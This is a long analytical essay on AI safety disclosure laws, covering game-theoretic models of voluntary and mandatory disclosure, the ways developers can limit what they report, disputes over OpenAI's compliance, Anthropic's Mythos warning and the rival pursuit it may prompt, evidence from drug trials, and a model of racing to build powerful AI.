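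Without a mandate, the developer could publish a good result and hide a bad one. If customers took silence to mean that it hadn't tested, it would earn $2,500 after a good result and $1,600 after a bad one. The average is $2,050, which is $450 more than it would earn without testing. Every such developer would therefore test, and customers would learn to read silence as a bad result. Testing would still pay, because a developer that skipped the test would be assumed to have a bad result and earn only $900.

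In this case, customers learn everything when disclosure is voluntary and nothing when it is mandatory, and the information is worth $50 to them. Under voluntary disclosure, the developer earns $1,580 after paying for the test, $20 less than under the mandate, so it would prefer to commit to not testing. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* finds a similar incentive in a more general model, in which a sender would like to commit to acquiring no information but secretly acquires it anyway, which benefits the receiver.

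But voluntary disclosure can also lead to too much testing. If the test cost $300, every developer would still run it under voluntary disclosure, even though the information is worth only $150 to customers and the developer together. A mandate would then save money by discouraging the test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, some firms never test because testing costs them too much. Firms with bad results can therefore stay silent and pass as untested. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can then be better for society. A mandate makes firms disclose the bad results they have, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and so produces more good results, which they willingly share.

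### Does this apply to AI developers?

The problem disappears if the government can control testing perfectly, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, but it seldom can. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, for example, but not for a heavier one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and SB 53 lets California sue a large developer that doesn't do the testing promised in its own framework. Both laws make it risky to skip testing altogether. But finding a dangerous capability can take weeks of better prompts, extra tools and further training, and a developer can run the required test and stop early. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model lacked the capability or the testers had not looked hard enough.

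A developer also learns a good deal about its model from training and using it, before any formal test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have such early knowledge, customers will take a decision not to test as a bad sign. A leading developer that published no biological tests for its best model would therefore attract suspicion. This weakens the incentive to skip tests, at least the ones everyone expects.

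*Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about firms that investigate their suppliers' environmental and social records. If a firm doesn't yet know its suppliers' effects, the market learns most when the firm can investigate in private and choose what to publish. If the firm already knows them, the better mandate makes its investigation visible and requires it to disclose the results. On this reasoning, a disclosure duty is safer for risks that developers already understand than for ones they have barely begun to study.

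Stricter enforcement won't necessarily help. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) model a firm that may be caught and fined for hiding what it found. Tougher enforcement makes the firm report less selectively but also makes it search less, because it can be fined for concealment only if it has found something to conceal.

Liability for harm can make companies more tempted not to find out whether their products are dangerous. *Choosing Ignorance*, an article in the Cornell Law Review from the 1990s, argues that a manufacturer that does no safety research can generally avoid liability, because neither plaintiffs nor government programs are likely to do the research themselves. Voluntary research might give plaintiffs the evidence they need. This argument is weaker for released AI models, because outsiders can test them much more easily than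 they can study a product's long-term health effects, but it still holds for models that only the developer can use.

Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk, because they expect full compensation. This finding offers little reassurance about AI, because a catastrophe could kill people who never bought anything from the developer and could cost more than the developer can pay. Customers who bear none of the risk also won't reward good test results, so a regulator's reaction may matter more than theirs.

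Evidence from medical devices suggests that disclosure of bad news changes what firms develop. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation fell by 17 percent in the device markets affected by a large release of negative product information. Firms responded mainly to what they learned about competitors' products, rather than to losing the ability to hide bad news about their own. The fall was smaller where devices had no close substitutes, and the new devices were more incremental but safer and of higher quality. The study measured innovation, so it doesn't show whether firms tested less. Whether AI developers test less because of the new laws is still conjecture.

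### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Even incomplete disclosure can help the people who receive it. Erlei and colleagues simulated a market in which participants worked on three kinds of task, including judging whether a hotel review was deceptive, over ten rounds. In each round, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Some were "lemons", the economist's term for products whose poor quality buyers can't see.

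The researchers assigned participants to markets with a low, medium or high share of lemons. In each kind of market, one group saw no scores and another saw only the accuracy scores. A seventh group saw both scores in a market with many lemons.

Participants who saw no scores delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Those who saw accuracy scores were much better at avoiding lemons. They delegated about as often as before but chose better systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The improvement was smaller where lemons dominated the market.

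Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still used AI too little. The good systems were right 90 percent of the time, but participants delegated only about 58 percent of decisions. They did around 20 percent worse than they would have by delegating everything. On average, they performed about as well as participants who saw only accuracy scores in a market with few lemons.

The experiment found that a short summary can be useful even if it leaves out something important, which is encouraging for lawmakers. But it measured only a direct effect, because the researchers set the scores themselves. Sellers could not hide a bad score, skip a test or improve the score customers saw while neglecting the one they didn't see.

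### Five ways to disclose less

Some Colorado employers excluded local applicants so that they wouldn't have to advertise pay. AI developers have quieter options, most of them legal.

A developer can avoid the duty by staying below a threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls just below the computing threshold in California and New York, though it uses nine times as much computing as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer might get close to the same capability with less computing by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The $500 million revenue threshold is harder to avoid, since few companies would give up customers to avoid reporting, and the biggest developers are far above it. No well-documented case shows a developer limiting its computing or revenue for this reason, but such a decision would be hard for outsiders to detect.

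A developer can also delay disclosure by postponing a model's release, since SB 53's report isn't due until then. If a test goes badly, the developer can fix the model and publish results for the improved version. The public would often want that fix, but wouldn't learn that the dangerous capability had appeared. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in Transformer's 2025 article that developers should disclose breakthrough capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that others have more time to prepare. The EU's rules partly address this by requiring developers to notify the regulator soon after a model's training crosses the threshold.

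A developer can postpone a public report indefinitely by deploying a model only internally. California's lawmakers deliberately allowed this. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

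The July attack on Hugging Face showed what this can leave out, because it came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. But developers have always used models internally before releasing them, and the attack is not evidence that OpenAI kept these models internal to avoid disclosure.

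Redaction lets a developer publish a document without its most informative parts. Hattingh explains that almost any commercially valuable secret can count as a trade secret, including knowledge of what doesn't work and the fact that a developer has achieved a capability. If rivals could copy an efficient testing procedure once they knew its basic idea, a developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. Of the four state bills he reviewed in September 2025, all but California's let the attorney general request the unredacted document. He proposed letting states contest redactions and barring developers from withholding trade secrets the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

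Generous redaction rules could also make later laws harder to pass or defend. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let Massachusetts publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Hattingh says the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it. AI developers might make the same argument after some years of unchallenged redactions.

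Most developers probably have little need to redact, since they can write in general terms instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests the laws prompted developers to write more, but the added text didn't always commit them to anything an outsider could check.

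California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, has a similar weakness. It requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used. Shen, Liu and colleagues (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026) argue that such summaries often leave out information people need for the law to serve its purposes. A developer can truthfully state that its data include personal information without telling individuals whether theirs is included. Outsiders can hardly verify even the general statement, since questioning a finished model can't reveal, for example, whether the people in its training data gave consent.

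### The record so far

Before the laws took effect, even the leading developers published safety reports late or not at all. In 2023 the largest American developers promised the White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to Transformer. Some people argued that the promise didn't require a report on the day of release. SB 53 does require one by then for the models it covers.

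Disputes in 2026 have concerned the content of disclosures as well as their timing. The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex involved ambiguous wording in the company's framework, which OpenAI had tried to clarify in the model's safety report, according to Fortune. If this practice is acceptable, a developer can interpret a promise in the same report that is supposed to show it kept the promise.

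In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It should be easier to check whether assessments were published than how good a safeguard is.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes companies consistently setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this issue, and its cases are allegations rather than court findings, but it tracks changes to companies' policies closely. Without published frameworks, it would have had much less to compare with the companies' conduct.

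California has become more active too. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The lawsuit's caption relies on older consumer and nuisance laws, so the case may not settle how courts will read a developer's duty to follow its own framework.

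Alleged violations can increase even if developers are behaving no worse, because disclosure gives critics more statements to check. Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, studied rules in 53 countries that require companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. After countries introduced the rules, outside monitors identified significantly more misleading statements, especially from larger and more visible companies and where scrutiny was stronger. OpenAI's prominence in the 2026 record may similarly reflect how much it publishes and how closely people watch it, as well as its conduct.

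The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and the models' use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall is partly due to these changes. The 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline for the law but not evidence of its effects. Shen and colleagues write that the index makes developers easy to compare but does not make clear what each disclosure is meant to achieve.

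### Do mandates burden small firms?

In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that disclosure rules favor large companies. He points out that a company facing penalties for errors has to spend money ensuring its disclosures are accurate, which is harder for a startup that may not have a single lawyer than for a large company that may have thousands. If states require different documents, the startup also has to keep track of them all. He expects the AI industry to become more concentrated as a result. His firm has a stake in the argument because it invests in startups, but compliance does have fixed costs.

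The usual reply is that the laws exempt small firms. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office in July 2025, presented SB 53 as a requirement for the largest AI companies. The final law exempts developers below its computing threshold and requires a much lighter report from those that exceed it but fall below its revenue threshold. That report covers basic facts, such as supported languages, and resembles the short fact sheet Perault himself proposes. A startup that builds an application on someone else's model usually has no duty under SB 53.

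This answers most of the objection in California but leaves a difficulty for companies just above the threshold. If full compliance cost $3 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 0.6 percent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.03 percent from one earning $10 billion. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter bills failed. This gave established developers a head start, because a developer that already publishes a framework can adapt it, while a newcomer has to write one from scratch.

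Perault has a stronger case in Europe, where every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. The threshold for the heavier duties depends on computing rather than revenue, so a small European company could cross it with a single large training run. But the same Act also requires model developers to give information to the companies that build on their models, many of which are startups.

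Perault's constitutional objection would help large developers as much as small ones. American courts allow the government to require commercial disclosures mainly when they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California laws, one requiring companies to assess risks to children and the other requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation. If courts treated catastrophic-risk assessments as opinions of the same kind, developers might still have to publish a model's release date and supported languages, but could withhold their judgments about its dangers.

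## When a safety warning tells rivals about progress

Developers may also want to withhold their judgments about danger because of what rivals would learn from them. A safety warning is verifiable evidence from a developer that its model has a dangerous capability. It helps people whom the model could harm protect themselves, but it also lets rivals infer how far the developer has got, because a model that can break into a bank's computers is probably good at other difficult programming too. A rival may respond with pursuit, a decision to speed up its own development after seeing the disclosure.

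### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a few that maintainers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters it can later use to prove what it knew without revealing the details now. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

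The same announcement said Mythos had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a variety of coding tasks, so competitors didn't have to infer its abilities from the warning alone.

A week later, OpenAI expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals less restricted access to its models, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Willison (2026) called the new model OpenAI's answer to Mythos in a blog post, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview on April 21.

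The public record does not show that Anthropic's warning caused OpenAI's response. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Mythos, presents the expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own upcoming models, and dates the program to February. OpenAI had also been adding cybersecurity safeguards to its models since 2025. A week is a short time to train a new version of a model and arrange access to it, so at least some of the work probably began earlier. But Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI could have heard about it from one of them.

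Wider access for defenders doesn't amount to pursuit either. Evidence of pursuit would have to show that OpenAI brought forward a training run or a release, and Ding notes that public records can't settle whether it did. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts quickly to news of progress in general. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough. But those rumors were about mathematics and included no warning of danger.

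The defensive benefits are easier to document. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented.

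### A model of warnings and pursuit

Ding's model has one developer and one rival. The developer runs a safety test and privately learns whether its AI model has a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has passed a technical milestone but the rival could still catch up. Dangerous findings are more common among advanced developers, but less advanced ones sometimes also get them.

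A developer that finds a danger can publish the evidence or stay silent. One that finds nothing has no evidence to publish, so it cannot issue a false warning. Publishing also takes money or effort, for example to pay for outside validation or to remove details that would help attackers. The amount varies, and only the developer knows it.

The warning proves that the danger exists but, unlike Anthropic's announcement, includes no benchmark scores or other direct evidence of progress. Ding leaves such evidence out to isolate what a rival would infer from the warning itself.

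The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up is more valuable if the developer is advanced, because the rival has more business to lose by waiting. It is also more costly if the danger is real, because rushed research makes an accident more likely and an accident would hurt both companies. These are the values in Ding's numerical example:

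| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the test finds a danger | 0.2 |
| q | Chance that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.7 |
| q₀ | Chance that a developer without one is advanced | 0.1 |
| v_H, v_L | Rival's gain from speeding up if the developer is advanced, or is not | 10, 0 |
| c | Rival's basic cost of speeding up | 3 |
| h | Rival's extra cost if the danger is real | 3 |
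| K_H, K_L | Loss from pursuit to an advanced developer, or to a less advanced one | 3, 1 |
| C | Highest possible cost of publishing (all costs from 0 to C are equally likely) | 12 |

With no news, the rival thinks there is a 22 percent chance that the developer is advanced. Its expected gain from speeding up is 2.2 and its expected cost is 3.6, so it keeps to its plan. After a warning, the danger is certain and the cost rises to 6. The rival now speeds up only if the chance that the developer is advanced is at least

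u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L) = (3 + 3 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.6

If the rival saw a dangerous finding picked at random, it would put this chance at q = 0.7 and speed up. So a warning can provoke a rival even though it also confirms that rushing is dangerous. If q were below u, the rival would never pursue.

### Why advanced developers withhold more

Developers choose which findings the rival sees. Let b be the developer's return from publishing. It includes the value to the developer of a lower accident risk, plus any outside reward such as publicity or a subsidy. Let x be the chance that the rival responds to a warning with pursuit. The developer publishes if its cost of doing so is no more than

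b − Kx

where K is K_H for an advanced developer and K_L for a less advanced one. Pursuit costs an advanced developer more because it has a lead to lose, so it has a lower limit and stays silent more often. This is a form of the proprietary cost that stops voluntary disclosure from unraveling, except that the companies with most to hide are now the most advanced ones rather than the worst.

Suppose b is 4. If the rival never pursued, both kinds of developer would publish a third of their dangerous findings. Advanced developers would issue 70 percent of warnings, so the rival would want to pursue. If the rival always pursued, advanced developers would publish only about 8 percent of their dangerous findings, and other developers would publish 25 percent. Advanced developers would then issue 44 percent of warnings, so the rival wouldn't want to pursue.

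The equilibrium lies between these cases, where exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced developers and the rival is indifferent. As long as q exceeds u, the rival pursues with probability b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 6.6

At b = 4, pursuit therefore follows 60.6 percent of warnings. Advanced developers publish 18.2 percent of their dangerous findings, and less advanced developers publish 28.3 percent. If publishing would cost 3, a less advanced developer publishes because its limit is 3.39, but an advanced developer with the same evidence does not because its limit is 2.18.

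Companies don't have to choose at random whether to speed up for this to happen. Ding shows that much the same result holds if rivals have different costs and only those that can speed up cheaply do so.

### Does the warning make an accident less likely?

In the example, the chance of an accident is 3.6 percent if nobody can issue a warning. A warning lets defenders act, which lowers the chance by 3 percentage points, while pursuit raises it by 4. At b = 4, a warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average, because the 3-point reduction is larger than 60.6 percent of the 4-point increase. Developers issue warnings in 4.2 percent of cases, so the overall chance of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points.

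If b rises to 7, more developers publish, but the rival now pursues after every warning. Each warning raises the chance of an accident by 1 point, and developers issue warnings in 7.7 percent of cases, so the overall chance rises by 0.077 points.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk if there is no outside reward, because a developer would then publish only if the protection from accidents were worth more to it than the cost of publishing and the harm from pursuit, including the extra accidents. This protection is worth 0.75 to the developer, and the rest of b is the outside reward. With no outside reward, b is 0.75, pursuit follows about 11 percent of warnings, and accident risk falls by 0.020 points. A moderate reward that raises b to about 2.5 leads to more warnings and lowers the risk by 0.039 points. Once b exceeds 4.95, warnings do more harm than good.

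Altman's complaint about marketing is relevant to this result, whether or not it was fair. If a company gains customers or prestige by announcing that its model is dangerous, its willingness to publish no longer shows that the warning makes people safer. That inference also fails if the warning protects the developer's own users while rivals' pursuit endangers others.

A larger reward is also hard to detect from the warnings. As the reward b rises from 0 to 6.6, the share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 60 percent, while the probability that the rival pursues rises from 0 to 1. A larger reward gives advanced developers more reason to publish, but the rival responds by pursuing more often, which discourages some of them. A regulator that checked only whether the warnings were accurate and how advanced the developers were would miss the faster race.

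### A confidential channel

Suppose the developer can also report a danger to defenders without its rival finding out. This confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and it is worth 3.75 to the developer instead of 4. When b = 4, adding this option cuts the share of public warnings that lead to pursuit from 60.6 to 8.3 percent, and accident risk falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024.

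An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids the risk of losing 3 if the rival pursues. It is indifferent between confidential and public reporting when the chance of pursuit is 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent. If pursuit were more likely, every advanced developer would report confidentially, only less advanced ones would warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to pursue. In equilibrium, about a third of the advanced developers that report do so confidentially, and both kinds of developer disclose more of their dangerous findings than before.

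Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders and also announced the danger publicly. Much of the measurable benefit came from the access. Landolt and colleagues model a contest between attackers and defenders, and find that defenders do better when a developer gives them a new AI model first instead of releasing it to everyone at once. Their contest includes no rival developer, so it leaves out the harm from rivals trying to catch up. Anthropic could have given its partners access without a public announcement, though it might then have recruited fewer of them. At least one rival would still have known about the model, because Google was a launch partner.

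### What a publication mandate would do

If a law required developers to publish every dangerous finding, advanced developers could no longer protect themselves by staying silent, and 70 percent of warnings would come from them. Ding points out that the rival would pursue after every warning. Ding doesn't calculate how this would affect accident risk, so the mandate figures below extend the paper's example and are not Ding's results.

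The test finds a danger in 20 percent of cases. Each published finding lowers accident risk by 3 points through defense and raises it by 4 through pursuit. The overall change is

0.2 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 0.002

The chance of an accident therefore rises from 3.6 to 3.8 percent. That is more than twice the rise under voluntary disclosure with b = 7, because the law makes developers disclose all their dangerous findings instead of 38 percent of them.

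If defenders' response to the warning lowered accident risk by 5 points instead of 3, the mandate would lower overall risk by 0.2 points instead of raising it. Voluntary disclosure, with the same outside reward as in the case with b = 4, would lower it by only 0.11 points. The mandate lowers risk more than voluntary disclosure does once the defensive benefit reaches about 4.4 points, slightly above the 4-point harm from pursuit.

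| Arrangement | Dangerous findings disclosed (advanced / other developers) | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, b = 4 | 18% / 28% | 60.6% | −0.024 | Ding |
| Voluntary, b = 7 | 33% / 50% | 100% | +0.077 | Ding |
| Voluntary, b = 4, with confidential channel | 31% / 33% | 8.3% | −0.159 | Ding |
| Public mandate | 100% / 100% | 100% | +0.2 | Extension |
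| Public mandate, stronger defense (5 points) | 100% / 100% | 100% | −0.2 | Extension |
| Confidential mandate, no leaks | 100% / 100% | No public warning | −0.4 | Extension |

The last row assumes that developers must send every dangerous finding to defenders in confidence, and that doing so has the 2-point benefit from the earlier example. This requirement gives the largest reduction in the table because every finding reaches some defenders and none reaches the rival.

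The effect of a public mandate also depends on how much the rival would lose in an accident, which is 100 in the example. If the loss were more than 125, u would rise above 0.7 and the rival would not pursue even under a public mandate. The mandate would then lower accident risk by 0.6 points. Rules that make developers pay for the accidents they cause could therefore change the effect of a disclosure law.

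All of this assumes developers test as thoroughly under the mandate as before, which they may not. The example also has a single rival that learns nothing from any other source. Real rivals hear rumors, hire each other's staff and read benchmark scores, so a warning may add little to what they already believe.

No current law in California, New York or the EU closely matches the mandate in the calculation. These laws don't require developers to publish test results before release, and rivals can soon try a released model themselves. The calculation applies better to Peter Wildeford's proposal that developers disclose breakthrough capabilities earlier, which they may notice months before release.

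The effect probably also varies with the kind of danger. When a model finds flaws in software, the maintainers can repair them, often within weeks. Defenders can do much less in that time with evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer than a software patch. A public warning about this danger might protect people less than the Mythos warning, yet reveal as much to rivals about progress. This is conjecture, as nobody has measured either effect.

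### When news of a lead deters rivals

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, but news of a competitor's progress can also persuade a company to give up. In an invented example, a contract worth 10 goes to whichever of two companies finishes a product first, and speeding up costs 2. A company that learns it is slightly behind might raise its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent by speeding up. That gain is worth 3, which is more than the cost, so the company speeds up. If it learns that it is far behind, speeding up might raise its chance only from 2 to 7 percent. That gain is worth just 0.5, so the company won't speed up and may leave the race.

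In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) finds that when each firm's progress is private, a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one. Cost presumably matters because it gives a discouraged rival a reason to stop. Ding also describes two papers from 2026. In one, Kocourek and Eugen Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. In the other, by Shao, Wu and Zhang, rivals learn from a disclosed milestone that the goal is feasible and that the discloser has a wider lead, and firms disclose when the lead discourages rivals more than the feasibility encourages them.

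The models differ mainly over whether the rival gains more or less from extra effort once it knows that the other firm is ahead. In Ding's notation, news of progress encourages pursuit if v_H is greater than v_L and discourages it if v_H is smaller, as it would be if the developer's lead were too large to close. If the news discourages pursuit, advanced developers would want to publish their progress and would be overrepresented among those who issue voluntary warnings, instead of underrepresented.

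The largest AI developers seem more likely to try to catch up with a rival than to give up. A drug patent can keep competitors out of a market for years, but a developer that builds a more capable AI model gets no exclusive right to that capability. In its announcement, Anthropic predicted that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread to others. A company that expects to catch up within months has good reason to try. A smaller company that can't afford the next training run may well give up, and might buy access to the leader's model instead of building its own.

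### How drug companies react to rivals' results

Drug development offers the best field evidence, because companies run long, expensive trials and several laws have forced them to disclose more about those trials. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that when a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early-stage trial, other companies invested less in the same therapeutic area, but they invested more when the rival was weak. This fits the theory that firms pursue only rivals they can catch.

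The content of the news matters too. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) examined how trial results for one drug affected the development of others. It separated drugs that work the same way in the body, from whose results a company can learn about its own drug, from drugs in the same therapeutic class, which may compete for the same patients. The outcome was the monthly chance that a company would start a Phase 2 trial, the first serious test of whether a drug works. This chance averaged about 1 percent.

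| Results other companies reported (one standard deviation more) | Drugs that work the same way | Drugs in the same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| Successful Phase 2 trials | +1.65 points | −1.08 points |
| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials | −1.17 points | +1.86 points |

Others were more likely to continue after a similar drug succeeded and less likely to after a competing drug did. The estimate of −1.08 is only weakly significant, but the other three are more strongly significant, and they are large compared with the average. A safety warning from an AI developer contains both kinds of news because it shows that a capability is achievable and that a competitor has it. The analogy is imperfect because published trial results include technical details, whereas Ding's warning gives the rival no instructions.

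American disclosure rules have also slowed drug companies down instead of spurring them to pursue rivals. A rule that took effect in 2017 required companies to report the results of more trials on time. The share of Phase 2 trials with results reported within two years of completion rose from 68 to 78 percent, and from 60 to 75 percent for unsuccessful trials. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that the median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. The share of Phase 1 trials with a follow-up trial within a year fell from almost 70 percent to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years averaged fewer than four active sites, down from about eight.

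The researchers think companies were waiting to learn from each other's results before spending more of their own money. Comparing trials before and after 2017 can't prove this, because trials might have slowed for other reasons. But two findings support their explanation. Companies slowed down more when many trials of similar drugs had finished but not yet reported results. Universities and other non-industry sponsors also disclosed much more after the rule, yet their trials slowed little if at all.

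An earlier law, from 2007, had a related effect by requiring companies to disclose detailed trial results. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied industry drug projects from 2002 to 2012 and found that after this requirement, companies became about 5 percent more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. The effect was stronger for diseases where companies ran most of the trials. The law revealed less where academics did much of the research, because they had begun disclosing more in 2004, when leading medical journals required it.

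Before 2007, a company was less likely to suspend a project when its competitors suspended theirs, presumably because it saw an opportunity. After the law, it was more likely to, because it could read why the other projects had failed. Serious side effects became less frequent, but the number of active projects grew more slowly. Hsu and colleagues estimate that the health gains from safer drugs and the losses from reduced investment were similar in size.

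These slowdowns are probably a poor guide to how AI developers would react to safety warnings. Most drug candidates fail (96 percent, in one estimate that Hsu and colleagues cite), so a law that reveals all results mostly reveals failures. A safety warning reveals that a model can do something difficult, so it is more like news that a similar drug has succeeded, which made companies more likely to start trials. A drug company also gains less from copying a success than an AI developer would, because regulators usually give the first company at least five years of exclusive rights.

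Evidence from patents is mixed as well. Since 2000, the United States has published most patent applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it grants the patent. Hsu and colleagues cite Kim and Valentine (2021) among studies finding that firms required to disclose their innovations often invested less, for fear that competitors would learn from the disclosures. They also compare their finding that drug companies invested more efficiently after 2007 with work on patents by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023). Patents reveal only successful inventions that a firm has chosen to protect, so they provide little evidence about forced disclosure of unfinished work.

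Ding's prediction that an indirect signal can attract rivals has some support from outside research races. According to the paper, a 2025 study by Heinle and colleagues found that when companies issued short-term earnings forecasts, competitors inferred that those companies' long-term prospects were also good and invested more. But in that setting, the companies with the best prospects had more reason to issue forecasts, because investors rewarded them for it.

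Like Ding's advanced developers, drug companies withhold results for competitive reasons. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that after regulators approved a competitor's drug, a company became 13 percent less likely to report its own trial results. A mandate makes withholding results harder, but a company can still avoid disclosure by not running the trial. Wang (2024) found that under mandatory disclosure, the companies most at risk of losing an informational advantage were less inclined to start new trials.

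## When developers can see how far ahead their rivals are

A safety warning or a trial result gives rivals a hint about one company's progress. If every developer has to publish its test results, all of them can work out roughly who is ahead and by how much. Whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous depends largely on how close it turns out to be.

### A race in which safety costs speed

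*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

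A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skipping precautions can help a team. Abandoning all precautions adds at most 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, that is enough to overtake any rival that stays fully safe, but if μ is 10, it seldom makes up for a weak start.

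Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the table, x is a team's capability, Δ is the gap between the best two teams, and K = en − e + 1. Safety cannot exceed 1.

| Teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, low μ | Chance of disaster, higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
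| Only their own | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K), if μ < K | Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

### Two teams, worked out

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that cuts its safety from 100 to 99 percent raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. It also adds a one-point risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so both teams stay fully safe.

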